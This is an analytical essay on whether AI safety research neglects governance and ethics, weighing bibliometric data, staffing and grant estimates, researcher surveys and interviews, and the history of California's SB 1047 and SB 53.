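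In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords for safety or ethics. A language model then removed irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. About 45% matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and fewer than 10% both.

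Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written papers together and found that 83% of collaborations were between people in the same category. They also followed chains of co-authors, where each step links two people who wrote a paper together. Within five steps, they could connect 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

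The separation is real, but the 83% figure overstates it. Among people with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had work that matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also warned that contact between the groups depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the groups. That share was still 53% after the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network and has little to do with those labels.

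None of this measures how technical the field is, because an ethics paper that proposes an algorithm for removing bias can be as technical as a safety paper. The study does lend some support to Krueger's remark that his community doesn't really understand AI ethics researchers.

Counts of alignment papers can also mislead because some alignment methods have become ordinary product engineering. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a hand-built history of the field up to June 2026, counts 25 preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback and related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. By then companies used these methods to tune most commercial chatbots, and presumably many of the people writing about them had no special interest in preventing catastrophe. Counting all those papers as work by the AI safety community makes the community look more technical than it is.

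### The community's own culture

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the separate intellectual ecosystem that Transformer described. They examined its career advice, web forums, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, and asked how these hold the community together.

They illustrated the process with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about humanity's future. She then takes a job building language models, and in her spare time reads papers from the same forums on how to make the models safer. Her reading, friends and career all come from one community, so she may seldom meet anyone who defines the problem differently.

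This could explain why Ahmed and colleagues found the community's proposals so narrowly technical. They reached this judgement by studying the community's practices, and it does not include a proportion of technical to other work. They also observed that members had spread into policy organisations as well as companies and universities. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy described a related project by the same group on the working practices of alignment specialists.

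Ahmed and colleagues traced the community from the early 2000s to the aftermath of FTX's bankruptcy, so their description predates MIRI's turn to politics and most of the government institutes for AI safety. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund gave the community large sums in 2022 and dissolved when the company went bankrupt.

### Staff

Stephen McAleese has made the best-known estimates of how many people work in AI safety. He estimated that in 2022 about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work, including governance, policy and advocacy. For 2025 he estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff. The non-technical share therefore rose from 25% to about 45%, which looks like strong evidence that the field corrected an imbalance.

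McAleese made the 2025 estimate by listing organisations he found through web searches and an AI research tool. He then guessed how many people at each worked on AI safety, based on their websites, staff profiles and publications. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that the result is closer to a count of staff at known safety organisations than a count of everyone doing the work. That researcher put the centre's technical staff at about 18, where McAleese had listed 10. The estimate also left out many university researchers and Chinese groups.

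The counts for companies are the least certain. McAleese listed 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and readers who knew the companies thought some of these figures were low. He acknowledged that he could be undercounting, especially people who work on safety only part of the time. If he missed 400 technical staff, the non-technical share for 2025 would fall to a third (500 of 1,500).

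His non-technical figure may also be too high. It includes 50 people at the European AI Office, which enforces a broad AI law, and 15 at the AI Now Institute, which has criticised people who warn of extinction. It also includes 25 at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. A staff member there guessed that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant, and suspected a similar problem at the Ada Lovelace Institute. Excluding the AI Office, AI Now and three quarters of the people at the other two institutions would lower his figure by roughly 100.

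Even the rise since 2022 is doubtful, because McAleese's 2025 list was much longer than his first. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for about 290 of the non-technical staff and about 400 of the technical staff on the 2025 list. If they were the same size in 2022, the non-technical share was already 42%. Some must have grown since then, so the true figure for 2022 was probably lower, but much of the apparent rise comes from counting organisations that the first list missed.

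| Count | Technical | Non-technical | Non-technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's estimate for 2022 | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| 2022, rebuilt from his 2025 list with sizes held constant | 400 | 290 | 42% |
| McAleese's estimate for 2025 | 600 | 500 | 45% |
| 2025, adding 400 technical staff at companies | 1,000 | 500 | 33% |
| 2025, also removing 100 non-technical staff with other concerns | 1,000 | 400 | 29% |

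Governance work clearly grew. McAleese found 45 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar in 2022, and more than 300 in 2025. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* includes 82 events from 2024 to mid-2026, not counting grants. Governance is the largest category, with 26 events, mostly summits, laws and commitments. The compiler warns that such totals partly reflect how thoroughly people have searched for recent events.

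A job category also doesn't show what people think. McAleese listed Krueger's research group, which he counted as having 15 staff, as technical, although Krueger clearly doesn't hold the strong belief.

### Grants and company money

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, provides most of the charitable money for AI safety. It gets most of its funds from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of donors, the foundation gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, out of roughly $550 million from all the donors listed.

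Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the foundation's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. It gives no matching figure for governance. The 2025 technical grants equal 39% of the estimated $400 million. That percentage is rough, because the digest's compiler added up published grants from two broad funds, while the foundation reported one team's programme.

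The other 61% did not all go to governance, because the foundation has a separate programme for training people and building organisations. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* describes this programme, which covers alignment, policy, forecasting, information security and economics together. The governance grants are also partly technical. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on governance invited work on law, international coordination and "technical AI governance", which includes methods for checking whether a country is secretly training a large model. Typical grants were $200,000 to $2 million a year.

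*A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts 2023 funding at $18.4 million for governance and $24.6 million for technical safety, so governance received 43% of the two combined. It describes a 46-fold rise in governance money since 2018, but that comparison leaves out 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. That grant was three times the 2023 governance total. Large grants also distort the technical figures. Most of Open Philanthropy's technical spending in 2017 was a single $30 million grant to OpenAI.

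The dataset is also incomplete. It puts Open Philanthropy's technical grants in 2024 at about $28 million, while the foundation's own figure is $46 million. Its largest category is "field-building", which is separate from technical research and governance and accounts for $326 million of the $764 million in grants listed. This category includes much of the money for the British government's AI safety institute. The institute does technical work by testing models, but it is also a new public body with access to companies' systems, the sort of institution critics say the field neglects. Counting its budget as either technical or governance spending would change the result.

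Other donors are also hard to classify. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $29 million of its $34 million to AI in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025), which does not separate research from policy. The fund's main backer, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, lists priorities that include liability laws, speed limits on AI development, off-switches and committees with a veto. EA Funds, which makes smaller grants, names both technical safety and governance as the main focus of its new AI fund.

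Private money goes much more clearly to technology. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists about $268 million of venture capital for five safety start-ups, all of which sell technical products, such as protection against attacks on AI systems or tools for interpreting models. Investors want a return, and work on a treaty doesn't offer one. The same dataset has only about $1 million in grants earmarked for interpretability, although researchers posted 657 preprints on the subject in 2025, so nearly all the money for that work must come from companies and general research budgets.

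The companies' own spending is probably the largest missing item. A company's announcements are a poor guide to it, as OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly found, but salaries allow a crude guess. Coefficient Giving says that some of the people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at large AI companies. If 400 such people cost $1 million each, the companies would spend $400 million a year on them, not counting chips. That would match the total the field's biggest donor is thought to have given in 2025, and nearly all of the companies' money would go to technical work.

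The balance could soon change again. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts that Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants will reach $1 billion in 2026, and it forecasts $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and gave nothing in this area in 2025. The foundation's AI priorities are biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. They do not include restraining companies like OpenAI, which is the kind of omission Pi would expect from a funder with an interest in the industry.

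### Why no ratio is the right one

Even if all these figures were accurate, a critic would still need to show that 55% technical staff, or 39% technical grants, is too much. An even split isn't necessarily correct. Coefficient Giving has traditionally aimed to divide its money so that an extra dollar does about the same good wherever it goes, which can happen at almost any ratio of technical to non-technical spending.

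The earlier formula, *p* × *q*, shows what the answer depends on (*p* for having adequate safety practices, *q* for everyone following them). Let *T* be spending on technical work and *G* spending on governance, and suppose that *p* grows in proportion to *Tᵃ* and *q* in proportion to *Gᵇ*. (This can only hold over a limited range, since a probability can't exceed 1.) For a fixed total budget, the product is greatest when

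*T* / *G* = *a* / *b*

The exponents measure how much spending raises *p* and *q*. If *a* is 0.2, doubling technical spending raises *p* by about 15%. If *b* is 0.1, doubling governance spending raises *q* by about 7%. The best split then gives two thirds of the budget to technical work. If the two exponents are swapped, it gives one third. The best split depends on how much spending helps, not on the present levels of *p* and *q*, so a very hard alignment problem is not in itself a reason to spend more on alignment.

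Nobody has measured *a* or *b*, and much of the disagreement in the field amounts to different guesses about them. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought political effort would achieve very little, which implies a small *b*. By 2024 MIRI had lost faith in technical work, which implies a small *a*, and it moved its staff accordingly. Coefficient Giving expanded its technical grants because it judged that more capable AI had made safety experiments more tractable, and that money and talent had become the main constraints. A critic of this decision has to dispute that judgement, because the $157 million figure alone doesn't show whether it was right.

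Company spending strengthens the critics' case against donors. In the example where two thirds of all spending should be technical, suppose companies already spend $400 million on technical safety and donors have $600 million to give. The best total for technical work is then about $667 million, so donors should add only $267 million and give the remaining $333 million, or 56%, to governance. This follows Nielsen's advice to fund what the market won't supply. The calculation assumes that a dollar of company research does as much for safety as a dollar of independent research. If Dai is right that much of the companies' alignment work is product development, company research does less, and donors would have a reason to put more of their money into technical research.

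## Surveys and interviews of AI safety researchers

Many leaders of the AI safety community seem to think that additional resources should go to politics rather than technical research. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees which fields most needed significantly more resources. Each person could choose up to three of fourteen fields. Of the 58 who answered, only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest.

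The gap is less dramatic than it looks in the ranking. If everyone had picked three fields at random, each field would have got about 21%. The leading options also overlap, so a respondent who favored political work could have used all three choices on different kinds of it. Few respondents prioritized technical research for *extra* resources, but the others could still have thought it essential.

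The organisers also asked whether people trying to prevent such catastrophes should put more or less effort into particular dangers, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Of 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort on the danger that a person or group uses AI to seize power and perhaps sets up a permanent authoritarian state. The average rating was +0.78 for this danger and −0.14 for takeovers by misaligned AI, which alignment research exists to prevent.

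This is some of the best survey evidence against the strong version of the charge. Alignment in Casper's narrow sense would not stop a would-be dictator, so the people who wanted more work on this danger evidently did not think obedient AI would make the world safe. Attendees also wrote memos for the meeting. According to the organisers' summary, which Claude Opus 4.6 mostly wrote and people then checked, the attendees broadly agreed that risks from aligned AI could be as important as alignment itself.

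The slight lean against more work on misaligned AI came almost entirely from respondents who expected AGI after 2032, who leaned substantially towards less such work. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards more. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and the median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by 2033. Perhaps those who expected AGI later thought companies would have time to fix the technical problem themselves. If so, some of the enthusiasm for political work comes from optimism that the technical problem will be solved.

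Automated alignment research complicates the result in the same way, since anyone who expects AI to do most of the technical work has a reason to steer people toward other work. Attendees disagreed about whether to expect that. Some memos described it as a workable strategy, while others questioned whether it amounted to more than "build a superintelligence and hope for the best". Attendees also disagreed about how well alignment was going. Some thought developers had dealt with most of the worrying signs in recent models, while others thought the models were already misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's survival if the models were more capable.

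### Who was invited

When the organisers published the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected to their presenting the answers as the views of leaders in AI safety. The commenter said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had them read memos by central figures in that group before polling them. Several widely read memos had argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeovers, the danger that ranked highest in the poll. The commenter guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

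An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably filled in the survey before reading them, though the organiser did not have full data on this. Another commenter listed five groups that the usual effective altruist circle leaves out: MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning researchers, people who study how AI systems interact with society, and Anthropic. An attendee thought that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

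This could bias the results in either direction. More people from MIRI and the pause campaigns would probably have raised the score for political work, while more academics and Anthropic staff might have raised the score for technical research. The organisers also published answers only from people who agreed to share them.

The question about effort was ambiguous too. Some respondents may have assumed that everything could grow, and others that they were dividing a fixed total, so that increasing one thing meant cutting another. That difference could explain an average as small as −0.14.

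An earlier survey, reported by Justen, Base and Li, compared technical and governance specialists. The organisers of a 2023 effective altruism meeting approached 54 AI safety experts, and 19 answered. Eight worked only on technical matters, eight only on governance, and three on both. When asked which kinds of people the field should try harder to recruit, both groups put information security experts first or joint first and current policymakers among their top choices. The technical specialists therefore wanted people from other fields as well as promising doctoral students in machine learning, whom they ranked as high as information security experts. With groups this small, one or two people could have changed the order.

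### Alignment researchers in 2024

Many of the leaders at the Summit do not do technical research. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reports on people closer to those critics have in mind. The company, which does alignment research itself, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 effective altruists.

The researchers generally did not think the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI, or that its projects covered the range of plausible approaches. More than 60% agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". This is evidence against the claim that researchers never consider holding the technology back, although the statement covers both pausing and slowing development and does not mention never building AGI.

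It is weaker evidence about the strong version because, as with the 2023 pause letter, people who think a technical solution would be enough may just want more time to find one.

When asked which technical directions were promising, the researchers preferred testing models and interpreting their internal workings. They were less enthusiastic about approaches that AE Studio grouped under "make the AI solve it", including Leike's plan, which OpenAI's Superalignment team was still pursuing in early 2024. They ranked theoretical work last.

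More than 55% of respondents thought alignment should be a more multidisciplinary field. One complained that it was "dominated by computer scientists who don't know much about human nature", and Dobbe and Krueger have said similar things. This respondent suggested more behavioural science and game theory, while others named neuroscience, cognitive psychology, law, sociology and ethics. But a researcher could want psychologists to help build better training methods and still see the task as technical.

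AE Studio recruited almost all its survey respondents by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. One reader had abandoned the survey because it was long and covered topics that didn't interest them. They suspected that it had attracted junior people with time to spare, and that a survey from a little-known company would put others off. AE Studio answered that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work, about 75% had done it for more than a year, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research had taken part.

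That reply shows that the respondents were real alignment researchers, but not that they were typical. People who read those forums have seen years of argument about pauses and governance. A company engineer who came to alignment from mainstream machine learning and never reads the forums would probably have missed the survey. The strong belief could be common among such engineers, if it is common anywhere.

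### What researchers said in interviews

In the best-known set of interviews, the answers sound more technical. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. It asked them to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented an existential catastrophe that AI would otherwise have caused, and to say what the community had done.

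Eight people brought up technical solutions, the most common answer. Seven said regulation, six said spreading a concern for safety among AI developers, four said improving society's understanding of the problem, and three said slowing AI down. People could give several answers. Two said they were unenthusiastic about regulation, and one opposed a slowdown.

Technical solutions led regulation by only eight mentions to seven, and the two categories overlap. Five of the eight people who mentioned technical solutions meant safety tests for advanced models, which companies could use voluntarily or regulators could require. Those who wanted regulation mostly wanted laws requiring such tests. Testing does little unless good tests exist and someone has the power to stop a company that fails them.

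The question's wording also favours technical answers. The interviewer asked what the AI safety *community* had done, and a community with many engineers might reasonably expect its main contribution to be engineering. Someone who expects this isn't claiming that non-technical work is unnecessary.

One interviewee came close to the strong version, suggesting that if the first five or so AGIs were well enough aligned, they might stop a sixth, unaligned one from seizing power. This idea is similar to the pivotal act but milder, with several AIs guarding the world instead of one. Daniel Filan, another interviewee, was sceptical.

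Others saw the danger as coming from outside the model. Krueger called humanity's inability to solve global coordination problems "the fundamental underlying issue". Gillian Hadfield worried that people would stop trusting banks, courts and other institutions once these relied on AI systems that did not follow social and legal rules. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and the chance of extreme, permanent inequality at about 5%. She favoured making AI openly available so that elites could not keep the technology to themselves. This is a technological answer to a political problem, and is closer to what Morozov criticised than most alignment work is. However, she also said that whether poor people shared in the wealth would depend on politics.

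When the interviewer asked about the community's mistakes, several answers matched the critics' complaints, including that it was insular and had ignored policy in the past. Holly Elmore, who favours educating the public, thought many people in AI safety had an "elite disruptor mindset" and preferred clever private deals to democratic pressure. But another answer was that the community had campaigned for an unhelpful pause. The interviewer picked people partly for seniority and diversity of opinion, and nobody from MIRI was available, so the counts don't show how common these views are.

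*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on 25 interviews from August and September 2025. The participants came from AI companies, universities and a few other organisations, and most were general AI researchers rather than safety specialists. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

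Seventeen participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, and that laws and institutions would fall behind. Six feared that whoever automated AI research first could gain lasting power. Better alignment would not necessarily slow AI development or prevent power from becoming concentrated.

Field and colleagues also asked about red lines, limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if an AI crosses them. Participants were split. Some argued that a precise limit, such as a test score, soon stops tracking the danger it is meant to measure, while a vague one is impossible to enforce. A company researcher said that checking compliance would be "a nightmare". Five participants clearly preferred transparency, such as rules requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research, and they often raised this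 before the interviewer did.

The participants had considered restricting the technology and had reasons for their doubts, so the charge that researchers never consider it does not apply to them. However, only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part, and Field and colleagues looked for people who had written or thought about AI that improves itself. Researchers who find such questions irrelevant to their work probably declined.

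### Asking what happens if alignment works

People can want more money for policy whatever they think would be sufficient. A donor who thinks alignment is nine tenths of the problem might still follow Nielsen's advice and fund policy, because companies already pay for alignment research. The Summit survey is therefore mainly evidence about the weak version. On that version it partly supports the critics, because many respondents thought extra resources would do more good outside technical research.

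Estimates of doom also don't show whether a researcher holds the strong belief. The median respondent to the Summit survey put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. Two people could both give that figure and both think technical alignment has a 50% chance of working. One might expect no catastrophe if it works and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it fails, while the other expects a 20% chance if it works and 30% if it fails. The overall risk is 25% in both cases, but only the first person holds the strong belief.

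A survey could tell them apart by applying the test proposed earlier: "Suppose that when superintelligence first becomes possible, any developer can make it reliably do what its operators intend, at little extra cost. How likely is human extinction or permanent disempowerment anyway?" The question leaves open whether every developer would use the method and what the operators would want. It would also be worth asking about AI that reliably does what is good for people, since many researchers have this more ambitious aim in mind.

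No published survey appears to have put that question to alignment researchers. The nearest attempt is Rob Bensinger's, in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021). Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been

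- because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research, and
- because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

For the first question, he told respondents to compare the real future with one in which humanity made an enormous effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working together for the equivalent of 200 years before AGI arrived. The median answers to the first and second questions were 20% and 30%. The difference roughly indicates how much danger from misaligned AI would remain even after that research.

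Several respondents explained the difference in terms of *q*, the chance that everyone who matters follows adequate safety practices. One wrote that those who build AGI "might not follow what the technical research says to do". Another feared that competition would lead to disaster if alignment always made systems less capable. A third, who answered 20% and 90%, called enough technical research "necessary but not sufficient", which contradicts the strong version.

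One respondent, by contrast, thought it quite plausible that a massive research effort could fix coordination failures, even if it were limited to technical work on AI. This view is solutionism almost by definition, although the respondent imagined far more research than anyone expects.

Neither of Bensinger's questions separates out the danger from AI that does exactly what a warmonger or dictator intends, so the answers don't show how much total risk would remain if the technical problems were solved. The hypothetical research effort also involves politics. One respondent pointed out that a civilisation willing to pause everything for it would already be willing to give up some competitive advantage for safety, and that this willingness could itself remove most of the risk.

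The older *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) covers the dangers that Bensinger left out. In August 2020, it asked 135 safety and governance researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how it had probably happened. The 75 who replied divided their probability among five scenarios and "other". The survey defined two of the five, war and deliberate misuse, by what people do with AI rather than by an AI's own aims. Individual respondents had strong opinions, but the group as a whole rated the scenarios about equally likely.

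These researchers gave substantial weight to catastrophes that aligned AI might not prevent, but they were assuming that a catastrophe had happened. Someone who put the total risk at 1% and split it evenly among the types of catastrophe could still say that solving alignment would leave very little to worry about.

By June 2026, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward had asked forum readers, in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (2026), whether "AI alignment to humans will in practice avoid moral catastrophes to animals", and had asked the same about digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be conscious. Both statements have the right structure, because they assume alignment and ask what follows from it, but they address a different subject.

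The comments show why a survey has to define "alignment". One reader took it to mean that AI serves its users' and creators' goals, and concluded that alignment would do nothing to end factory farming. Another thought it required a real understanding of good and bad, which an AI would then apply to animals as well. These two readers could vote on opposite sides even if they agreed about what each kind of AI would do.

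Brazilek and her co-authors work at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings. They also polled a panel of 14 researchers. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* reported the results. A commenter counted about five panelists who mainly studied animal welfare or digital sentience, and doubted that anyone would call the panel representative of alignment research. CaML acknowledged the skew and called for a more rigorous study of opinion in the field.

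*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers from across AI, not just alignment. Specialist surveys have tended to take technical work as their starting point. In *Expert Survey* (2025), for example, researchers rated 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security by importance and tractability. The ratings can help a funder choose between technical projects, but not decide whether to fund technical projects at all.

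Without a direct answer, people rely on their impressions of colleagues, as Casper and Byrnes both did. Insiders' impressions have a poor record. In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance of losing much of the future's value because the field had failed to solve a technical problem. When he asked a similar question in 2021, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did. He thought the gap partly reflected changes in the field. The alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed wrongly expected their colleagues to think that AGI would arrive within five years and that alignment research was incompatible with making AI more capable. They also underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about significant progress on alignment before AGI.

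## Safety-motivated work on legislation and public institutions

Casper preferred to judge the AI safety community by its actions, and since 2023 some of those have been political. Organisations founded to prevent an AI catastrophe have helped write bills, lobbied governors and supplied staff to new government institutes. This record is mainly relevant to the weaker charge that the community puts too much of its effort into technical work. It is better evidence about advocates and companies than about ordinary researchers. Critics could also object that laws built around safety tests and computing thresholds may themselves be a technical fix.

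### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they help draft it and then campaign for it. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a release from his office, lists three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the sister organisation of the nonprofit that Hendrycks directs; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action. The third had a different motive. Its director, Teri Olle, wanted to hold "Big Tech accountable for their outsized influence and unchecked power".

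The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed both houses that August. It applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Anyone who modified such a model took on the same duties only if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, put the main threshold at roughly ten times the computing used for any model that existed in June 2024, so the bill was aimed at the next generation of models. A state agency would have revised the operations threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold.

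The duties followed the life of a model:

1. **Before training**, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and publish a safety plan. The plan had to explain how the company would test for danger and when it would order a shutdown.
2. **Before release**, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model. It could not use the model internally either, except for training, testing or complying with the law.
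3. **Every year after that**, it had to hire an outside auditor and send the state's attorney general a signed statement of compliance. It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from an AI that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

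The attorney general could sue. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations. A company that spent $1 billion on that computing could face a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation and up to $300 million for a later one.

Under the bill, employees could report a dangerous model to the state even if their employer had broken no law, and companies could not use contracts to stop them. Companies also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update anyone who used it on the investigation at least once a month. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024), legislators widened these protections shortly after workers at OpenAI and Google published a letter calling for them. Vox had also reported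 that OpenAI made departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing stock options. So people who had worked inside the laboratories helped shape one of the least technical parts of the bill.

### Where the companies stood

In a July letter, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood but offered to support it if Wiener made a long list of changes. It wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, which is hard to reconcile with believing that good engineering would be enough. It objected that nobody yet knew which rules worked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models might turn bad practices into law.

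Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. The state would require a company to publish a safety plan but let it choose the contents, and would mostly punish dishonesty about the plan. If a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic compared this with a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. No court would blame the laptop's manufacturer, because a laptop, unlike an AI system, can't be taught to refuse.

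That argument supports having liability, but it is a weak reason to rely on it. A company can't pay more than it owns, and there would be no courts after the kind of disaster MIRI expects. Anthropic also asked Wiener to remove the Frontier Model Division, the regulator that the bill would have created, and to limit whistleblower protection to reports of false statements and breaches of the company's own plan. An employee who thought the plan itself was dangerously weak would have had to rely on older laws for protection.

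Wiener accepted many of these requests. Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, described the result in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its three main jobs to an existing agency. They required developers to take "reasonable care" against critical harms instead of giving "reasonable assurance", which brought the bill into line with ordinary negligence law. The state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would still oversee the agency's work.

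On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It pointed out that some companies still had no safety plan, and that nothing prevented the others from misleading the public about theirs. On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. It argued that the federal government should handle weapons risks, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. It preferred voluntary commitments and a bill in Congress that would establish the federal AI safety institute in law. Google and Meta had also written to Wiener with concerns, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

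Some of the companies' own staff disagreed with them. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a statement of support. They included Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team until that May and now backed a bill that OpenAI opposed. This is some of the more direct evidence about technical researchers, but the companies employ thousands of people, signing took little effort, and not every signatory did research (one ran the legal department at xAI). The statement also focused on testing models and adding safeguards, so its signatories wanted a law to make companies do technical work.

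The wider coalition behind SB 1047 had other interests. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists among the bill's supporters unions of service workers, actors and ironworkers, more than 180 artists, and the National Organization for Women. Nancy Pelosi, the mayor of San Francisco and the US Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill.

### The governor's reasons

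Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that companies should face clear and enforceable consequences. But he thought a law that covered only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone relied on it for critical decisions or in a high-risk setting.

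Newsom's second objection, that danger depends on the setting as well as the model, is one a critic of solutionism could have made. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar point a few months earlier, when they criticized policymakers for looking for a threshold of computing power. But Newsom did not ask for a version that also covered small models or risky settings, and California was left with no binding rules on catastrophic risk. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had criticized the bill as both too weak and too strong, and that the governor's office had not raised these points while there was time to change the text.

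One argument for the threshold is that when a company releases a general-purpose model, nobody knows all the settings in which people will use it, so a rule that applies before release has to rely on something other than use. Training a model above the threshold is also expensive, so the companies it covers can afford to comply. But computing power becomes a poor measure of danger as training gets more efficient, which is also why MIRI's draft treaty restricts research as well as chips. Developers could soon stay below the threshold and still build a model as capable as one just above it in 2024.

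### What survived in California and New York

In June 2025, a group of experts appointed by Newsom recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener turned much of this advice into a second bill, SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had also sponsored the first bill, sponsored this one with the Secure AI Project. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists among the supporters Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which both do technical alignment research, as well as the Future of Life Institute, the state labour federation and Oakland Privacy. Every listed opponent is a business or trade association.

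Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 that September. It still preferred federal rules but wrote that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Newsom signed the bill exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies its strictest requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and justify any material change. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outsiders were involved in them. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

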